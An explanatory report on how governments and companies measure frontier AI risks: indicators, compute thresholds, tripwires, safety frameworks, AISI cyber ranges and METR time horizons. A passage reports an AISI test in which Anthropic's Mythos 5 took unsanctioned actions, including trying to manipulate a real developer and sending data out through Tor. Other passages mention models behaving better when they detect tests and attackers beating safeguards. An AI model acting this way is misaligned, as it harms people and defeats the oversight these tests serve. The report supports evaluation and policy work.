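# Measuring specific AI risks and using government research to change policy

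## How measurement of AI risks is meant to guide policy

Measuring AI risks for policy means testing AI models for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, and using the results to decide what the law should require of the companies that build them. The work mostly concerns *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Several governments have set up institutes to do this work since 2023, and the leading AI companies also run their own tests.

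Regulators struggle to keep pace with AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the first eight of the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and a ninth, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, will not take effect until December 2026. American rules would not come faster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three frontier AI bills under consideration in Congress, but notes that most of its measures would not apply for 18 months.

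Models change much faster than that. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent models which anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed model about a year before most of the SAFE AI Act could apply, even if Congress passed it tomorrow. A statute that described present models in detail would therefore be out of date when it took effect. The usual solution is to set a procedure in law (who tests, for what, and what follows from a bad result) and use measurements to fill in the details.

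### The six-step cycle

The procedure has six steps. The examples here follow one imaginary case, with invented numbers.

1. Name a harm. Officials fear that an AI model could help a person with no training to grow a dangerous virus.
2. Choose an indicator. They settle on the share of laboratory steps that a novice gets right with the model's help.
3. Measure it. Researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and count the correct steps in each.
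4. Compare the result with a threshold. The rules call for action if the first group does better by 20 percentage points, and it does better by 25.
5. Respond. The developer blocks questions about the virus for ordinary users before it releases the model.
6. Revise. A year later officials learn that novices who do well in the trial still fail in a real laboratory, and they replace the indicator.

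Car safety already works roughly like this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. But a crash test comes very close to the harm itself, because the crash affects the dummy much as it would a driver. AI testers can't stage a pandemic to see whether a chatbot would help cause it, so they have to measure things less closely tied to the harm.

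An *indicator* is a measurable quantity that tracks a risk nobody can observe directly. It becomes a *key risk indicator* once it has a stated level at which somebody must act, as the 20 points do above. Some indicators are *proxies*, used in place of the quantity of interest because they are easier to measure. The best-known proxy for a model's ability is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate training compute before anyone has tested the model, but two models with equal compute can differ considerably in ability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed level of compute, because the frontier moves with the technology and with the tools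 and permissions that people give a model.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do in use. Its result depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. An *uplift trial*, like the one the researchers ran in the example, compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures; the imaginary trial had too little. A test can err by passing a dangerous model, called a *missed danger*, or by failing a safe one, called a *false alarm*.

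### Capability, hazard and risk

People often use "capability", "hazard" and "risk" as if they meant the same thing, which causes a good deal of confusion about test results. For example, a model's ability to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software is a capability. It is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, if someone who wants to rob the bank could get hold of the model. The risk is how likely a robbery is, together with how much damage it would do. If the bank learns to repair flaws within hours, the risk falls even though the model's capability is unchanged.

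A laboratory test usually measures capability. Estimating risk also requires knowing how many people would attempt the attack, what else they lack, and how good the defenders are. It also requires a baseline of what existing software or search engines already allow. The risk a model adds beyond that baseline is its *marginal risk*. If the yearly chance of some attack is 1 in 1,000 without the model and 3 in 1,000 with it, the model adds a yearly risk of 2 in 1,000. Multiplying that by the damage from an attack gives the expected added loss per year.

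Limits can apply to either end of this chain. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which developers must add safeguards or take some other action. A *risk threshold* is the likelihood and severity of harm that society, or whoever sets the limit, will accept. *Mitigation* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, from chatbot filters to vaccine stockpiles. The EU uses the term *systemic risk* for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Scholars use *planned adaptive regulation* for laws that contain their own schedule, data collection and procedure for revision, so that the sixth step is part of the rule from the start.

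A model's ability is also different from its behaviour. Most commercial models can write some kinds of malicious code but will refuse when a user asks. Developers train this refusal behaviour into the model, and determined users can often undo it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. For misuse, then, a tester wants to know what the model could do for a person who had beaten the refusals. With loss of human control, the worry is what a model might do that nobody asked for. A high score for ability cannot settle that, so testers also need evidence about behaviour. Qiao and colleagues judge that the conditions that could trigger such catastrophes are still poorly understood, so even the first step of the cycle, naming the harm precisely, is unfinished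 for this risk.

### Who does the measuring

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models, often before release, and researches safeguards and ways to keep AI under human control. It also briefs ministers and shares findings with allied governments. AISI is a research body, not a regulator, and companies give it their models voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how quickly it can lose that access. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

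AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's functions among other ministries and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). AISI's website still names its former department. In October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI had over a hundred technical staff. Later that month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards.

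In the same speech, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which was created after earlier laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison works for expertise but less well for power, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, while AISI has no such right to enter an AI company or inspect its models.

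The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates frontier models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older initials remain in common use. The new name fits an executive order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". An administration can reshape the center at will unless a statute establishes it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law and authorise its funding.

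The center is small and unsettled. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Its director resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) identifies Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, as acting director. The center still had no permanent director in November. By then it had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could not check or use its new results. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, two former officials said anonymously that the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

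The terms of American testing are just as hard to find out. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. Hashim and colleagues consider the administration's current approach a de facto licensing system.

In the EU, the same organisation can both measure AI risks and enforce the rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and can demand information and seek fines. (Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, which the Commission groups into four levels of risk.) When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists.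 A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can formally alert it to a model that seems to pose a systemic risk, but the panel cannot make rules.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and several national institutes use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. But having an institute does not guarantee that a country measures AI risks. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries as of August 2026 and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used public information, so it would miss classified testing.

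### From Bletchley to late 2026

Companies acted slightly before governments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards once models reached specified levels of ability. About six weeks later the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States also announced institutes there to study those risks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a second summit that month, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and to say which risks they would treat as intolerable.

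Governments changed their emphasis in 2025. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February, and the American institute, which also had "Safety" in its name, became CAISI in June. Companies still kept adopting the frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The few official frameworks dealt largely with transparency and risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, though no company had shown that its model would.

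By the autumn of 2026 the argument had reached heads of government. Narayan promised in October that Britain would legislate "wherever necessary". On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham, who cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The institute also thought that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them, though it stressed the uncertainty. The international response will take longer. Burnham wants the G-20 to agree a compact on AI, with independent verification among its principles, during Britain's presidency in 2027, but he conceded that the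 world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November.

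## Choosing what to measure for each risk

Nobody can measure a risk such as "automated cyberattack" until someone has described how the harm would happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without a scenario, testers tend to measure whatever is easiest to mark. In cybersecurity, that has usually meant capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find hidden text.

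### From a named harm to an indicator

A better method is to write out the scenario, split it into steps, find the step that most limits the attacker, and choose a quantity that tracks it. The example here is an attack on a defended company network.

The scenario has to specify the attacker, the target and the goal. Suppose a criminal group with a few competent hackers uses an AI model to break into a manufacturer that installs its updates promptly and employs a security team. The group copies the company's data, locks the originals and demands a ransom. These details matter because a foreign intelligence service could take steps that these criminals can't, and at a company without a security team, the criminals wouldn't face their hardest problem.

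Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios of this sort. For each they estimated the expected damage from four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical case where 50 groups each make four hacking attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. An AI model could double that damage by doubling the chance of success, or by leaving the chance at 5% but enabling another 50 groups to make as many attempts. A test of hacking skill could easily miss those extra groups.

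Next, we split an attempt into steps. Each percentage below (also invented) is the chance that a group completes that step, given that it has completed the earlier ones.

1. Research the company and find a weak point: 90%.
2. Get into one computer: 50%.
3. Gain an administrator's control of the network: 70%.
4. Avoid the security team for long enough to finish: 20%.
5. Copy and lock the data: 80%.

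Multiplying the five probabilities gives the 5% chance of success. An AI model that made the research certain to succeed would raise that only to 5.6%. A model that increased the chance of avoiding the security team from 20% to 60% would raise the overall chance of success to 15% and the expected damage to $300 million.

Such percentages are rarely available for real attacks, so Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used cost to look for the limiting step. They asked ten security experts at Google what a typical colleague would need, without AI, to repeat 13 damaging attacks from the past. They divided each attack into seven phases and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost. Preparing the malicious software and other tools accounted for 36% of the cost on average and was a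 bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Research on the target accounted for 19%, and installing the software only 3%. These averages are rough, because a single attack, on the software company SolarWinds, raises the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

AI can now complete some of the expensive phases quickly and for little money. In an earlier trial, almost no one solved the harder puzzles in a capture-the-flag set, even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same set to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Using prompts that contained no expert knowledge, it solved each puzzle in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that broke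 into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. But Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching that network.

For a defended company, then, avoiding the security team is now the most likely limiting step. A suitable indicator would be the share of attempts in which a model with a fixed budget of time and computing reaches the protected data before a live security team finds and removes the model. Human attackers could face the same team to provide a baseline. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, though they warn that such tests are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) shows that AISI recognized this need early. It describes the institute's move from public puzzles to simulated networks designed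 around risk scenarios, and lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the puzzles' faults.

Even a good version of this indicator covers only one of the four factors. To track the number of attackers, officials would need a second indicator, such as how much skill a person needs to direct the model. Tests of single models can also miss what several models do together. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) warned that models that each fall below a danger threshold might exceed it collectively. Sperisen and colleagues later saw a small instance of this, when one AI model saved time and money by building on a break-in that another model had begun.

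Turning a test score into an estimate of damage is harder still. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI with given scores on two sets of hacking tasks would change each factor in one scenario. The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success, and they varied more as the tasks got harder. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. The researchers estimated that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For now, their method is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting losses.

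### Six kinds of indicator

The share of attempts that beat a security team is a capability score, one of six kinds of indicator officials can choose from. The ratings in this table are rough judgements because each kind works better for some risks than for others.

| Kind of indicator | Lead time | Cost | Validity | Openness to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Longest: developers can estimate it before training | Very low | Weak: it tracks general ability, not a particular danger | Fairly low: cutting compute usually weakens the model, but developers can add ability afterwards |
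| Capability scores | Weeks or months before release | A few dollars for puzzles, far more for trials with people | Fair for ability, poor for risk | Moderate: developers can train on similar tasks or test half-heartedly |
| Behavioural tendencies | Weeks or months before release | High: rare behaviour takes many runs to find | Uncertain outside the test | High: a model may behave better when it detects a test |
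| Strength of safeguards | Short: a new trick can defeat them overnight | Moderate but continual | Good for misuse of the developer's own service, nil once someone steals the model | Moderate: developers can block only the known tricks |
| Reported incidents | None for the first victims | Low once a reporting system exists | Good for common harms, poor for rare catastrophes | High: companies can fail to look or to report |
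| Society's exposure or resilience | Months or years | High: many organisations hold the data | Good for likely damage, weak for the danger of any one model | Moderate: owners can fix only what inspectors count |

Capability scores can give more warning than the table suggests, because downloadable models match closed ones only after a delay. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, but the gap has since narrowed, which shortens the warning. AISI cautions that the recent gap may not predict how soon downloadable models will match the latest jumps in ability.

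A July 2026 episode illustrates the difference between a behavioural tendency and an incident. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI made 122 test runs with seven models on simulated company networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer, which is an incident. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions, about 8%, is a measure of tendency, but it pools all seven models. AISI had also switched off the AI developers' cyber filters and given the models access to the open internet, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

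AISI discovered the episode because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A tester without such monitoring might have had nothing to report. A low count of incidents can therefore mean safe models or poor monitoring, so regulators need to know how thoroughly each company monitors for incidents before they compare the totals.

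Exposure and resilience get less attention than model tests, though they determine much of the damage. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several. Governments could do the same for hospitals or power companies. The number of serious faults the models find and the time the owners take to fix them would be a reasonable indicator of exposure to cyberattack.

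### Training compute as a proxy

Training compute is the only one of the six measures that can be estimated for a particular model before it exists, which explains much of its appeal to legislators. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for reporting requirements at 10^26. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them.

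Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using training compute as the measure. Researchers had found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, in a fairly regular pattern known as scaling laws, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A developer can calculate the compute cheaply, and the company that rents out the computers can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the threshold will generally produce a weaker model, which is what the regulator wants. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold spares small companies.

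Heim and Koessler also acknowledged the main objections. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Work done after the main training, such as fine-tuning or connecting the model to tools, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They still advised regulators to leave fine-tuning out of the count, partly because it typically added only about 1% to the total. That is a good reason to keep the accounting simple, but it also means that total compute is a poor measure of the ability gained from fine-tuning.

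Later evidence has strengthened the objections. AISI found that models performed up to 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when testers let them process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt rather than 10 million. Raising this limit takes no special skill, and the extra computing doesn't count as training. A model can also change after its first assessment. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that no model had finished before. A rule that classified each model once, by its compute, would miss the change.

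Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as a first filter to decide which developers had to notify the government and test their models. The test results, rather than compute, would then determine what happened next, including any safeguards. Compute can still serve as that filter, because a very large training run is a good reason to examine a model closely. Low training compute is a much weaker reason to skip the examination, since a smaller model with enough tools and running time may also be dangerous. Adding other triggers would reduce the number of dangerous models missed. Heim and Koessler suggested capability evaluations to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used.

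### Tripwires and candidate indicators

Once a filter has picked out a model, testers need to know which abilities would be alarming. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed six. A model would cross one of these tripwires if it could:

- advise a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
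- raise the chemical or biological weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to the level of a well-funded team of top experts
- raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services
- dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software flaws or ways to exploit them
- make professional persuasion dramatically more effective for each dollar spent
- do the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress in some other way

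Karnofsky chose his tripwires by five criteria: a plausible route to harm, safeguards that would be hard to prepare in time, very high potential damage, a description clear enough to guide a test, and some prospect of arriving soon. For damage, he looked for a real possibility of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Fraud falls short because, although AI might make it much easier, banks would probably respond to the early cases before the losses became enormous.

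He also proposed a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For biological weapons, amateurs with a model's help might attempt laboratory work as difficult as making a weapon, but with a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. Cheaper tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is very unlikely to guide an amateur through growing one, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. As frontier models pass the cheap tests, only the expensive ones can still rule out a dangerous capability. The hacking puzzles that Sperisen and colleagues used had roughly reached that point by April 2026.

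Karnofsky called his list a sketch. It rests on informal estimates of damage, and he thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A notable gap is that the list covers loss of control only indirectly, through AI research, and mentions the ability to evade oversight only as a possible addition.

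The table below gives two candidate indicators for each of four risks. Several adapt Karnofsky's suggested tests, and the others measure behaviour, incidents or exposure.

| Risk | Candidate indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | How much more often novices complete safe substitute laboratory tasks with a model than without | Help to trained scientists or state programmes; the difficulty of releasing a weapon |
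| Biological weapons | Share of DNA-synthesis companies that screen their orders | Weapons made without ordered DNA; any change in what models can do |
| Cyberattack | Share of attempts that reach protected data before a live security team stops them | Growth in the number of attackers; attacks on undefended targets |
| Cyberattack | Time that important organisations take to repair known software flaws | Flaws nobody has reported; stolen passwords |
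| Loss of control | Share of test runs in which a model takes an action nobody authorised | A model that behaves well only when it detects a test |
| Loss of control | Pace of AI progress compared with 2022–2024 | What the resulting models would try to do |
| Manipulation | Cost per changed vote in an experiment, using AI and using ordinary campaigning | Whether the effect lasts; slow loss of trust across society |
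| Manipulation | Number of AI-run influence campaigns that platforms report | Campaigns that nobody detects |

The two indicators for each risk are worth using together because they fail in different ways. If novices do much better with a model's help and few DNA companies screen their orders, officials have more cause for concern than either result alone would give them.

### Pairing risk with safeguards

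An alarming capability may be tolerable if the safeguards around it are strong enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs every key risk indicator with a *key control indicator*, which measures whether the safeguards work. A developer derives both from its *risk tolerance*, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. The tolerance and the level of the risk indicator together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards.

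In a simplified calculation, let r be the yearly chance of a particular disaster without safeguards, s the share of that risk the safeguards remove, and T the maximum tolerable yearly chance. The developer needs r × (1 − s) ≤ T, so s must be at least 1 − T/r. If the chance without safeguards is 4% and the tolerance is 1%, the safeguards must remove three-quarters of the risk. If a better model raises that chance to 8%, they must remove seven-eighths.

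Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a finished rule. A model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, would need a specified level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Other control indicators could measure how often users get past a model's refusals, or how much evidence the developer has that a dangerous model will not cause harm of its own accord. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could provide strong evidence of this for large language models.

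They argue that, in principle, regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. American aviation rules, for instance, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Airlines have records of many flights, but nobody has comparable data linking a Cybench score to the chance of a disaster. Murray and colleagues later tried to supply that link by gathering estimates, but these are still too uncertain to justify a figure like 60%.

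Company policies are even further from this ideal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria derived from the scheme of Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored each group from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and two others checked the results for consistency.

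Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

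Of the 12 companies, Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, and nine scored below 10%. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify what probability of that harm the company would accept. Eight companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk indicators, and none scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse. Ten scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more capable.

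The ranking deserves some caution. SaferAI produced the study, developed the scheme that supplied the criteria, and helped write G42's framework. Its researchers scored what companies had promised, not the quality of the promises or what the companies actually did. This helps explain why Meta finished ahead of Google DeepMind, which other assessments rate well above Meta. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the assessment. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable because anyone can check the documents for them.

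Companies can also remove numerical thresholds from their frameworks. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack.

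## How governments test models for dangerous capabilities

A numerical threshold is useful only if some test can produce the number. Government institutes, AI companies and outside evaluators mostly use five kinds of test: question sets, automated agent tasks, simulated environments, red-teaming (in which experts attack a model's safeguards) and randomised trials with people. Cost and realism both rise roughly in that order. Testers can run a question set on a new model within hours, but a laboratory trial can take a whole summer, and the models in it are out of date by the time the results are available.

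### Question sets

A question set is an exam written by specialists. The questions have known answers, and a program or an expert marks the model's replies. Testers often give human experts the same questions to see whether the model scores higher than they do. Well-known sets in biology include the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, both of which cover laboratory work.

The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A model that guesses on questions with four options will get about 25%, so a score of 30% shows very little knowledge. Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, and another model that scores 74% may be no better.

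Running such an exam costs little, but writing a hard one is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of creating GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, at about $100,000. The exam can also become too easy as models improve. Models first matched PhD-level scientists on AISI's open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and beat them by up to 60% by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

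A high score on a written exam doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Much laboratory skill is also manual, which these exams can't test.

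### Automated agent tasks

In an automated agent task, the model has to do something rather than explain how to do it. Testers give it a computer, some tools, a goal and a limit on how much text it can process, and a program checks whether the model reached the goal.

AISI has 96 such tasks for cybersecurity, graded by the experience a person would need to complete them. It uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task. Its success rate at a given level indicates how often it can complete, on its own, a single task that would otherwise require a person with that much experience.

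These tasks are too short to show whether a model can carry out a long attack whose steps depend on one another. An average score can also hide the skill that matters most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that OpenAI model with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. If attackers are limited by their ability to avoid the security team, the evasion result matters more to defenders than the other two.

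### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR pays skilled people to attempt many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it has a 50% success rate.

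To find this point, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An employer who wanted 80% reliability would therefore limit the model to tasks of two hours or less.

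The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as how long a model can keep working. The model may finish in a small fraction of the time a human would need. Equal proportional increases in the horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

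In March 2025, the best models METR had tested had a time horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached four hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Its successor came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but by then the test had few tasks hard enough for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the estimate literally.

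METR therefore built longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

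Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of testing models.

Time horizons are also hard to apply to work that a program can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons may overstate what models can do in ordinary work too. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded on its own staff's work, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

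For policy, the horizon is mainly evidence about two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research and AI that acts for long periods without supervision. A long horizon makes both more feasible.

### Simulated networks

A simulated environment combines many tasks into one. To test cyberattack skills, AISI builds networks of computers, which it calls *cyber ranges*, and tells a model to get from a starting point to a goal. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers normally run a model ten times and record how many attacks it completes and how many steps it completes on average. They include the average because two models that never finish the attack may still differ greatly in how far they get.

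In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step hacking test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But AISI's experts had planted the weaknesses in the test network, so it was guaranteed to be possible to break in.

AISI removed this advantage in its next major range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) sets out the aim, which was to see whether a model could find its own way through a well-designed network with no deliberate route. A security company, SpecterOps, helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. The models received a single instruction,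 to take administrative control of the research part of the network, and no human help. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

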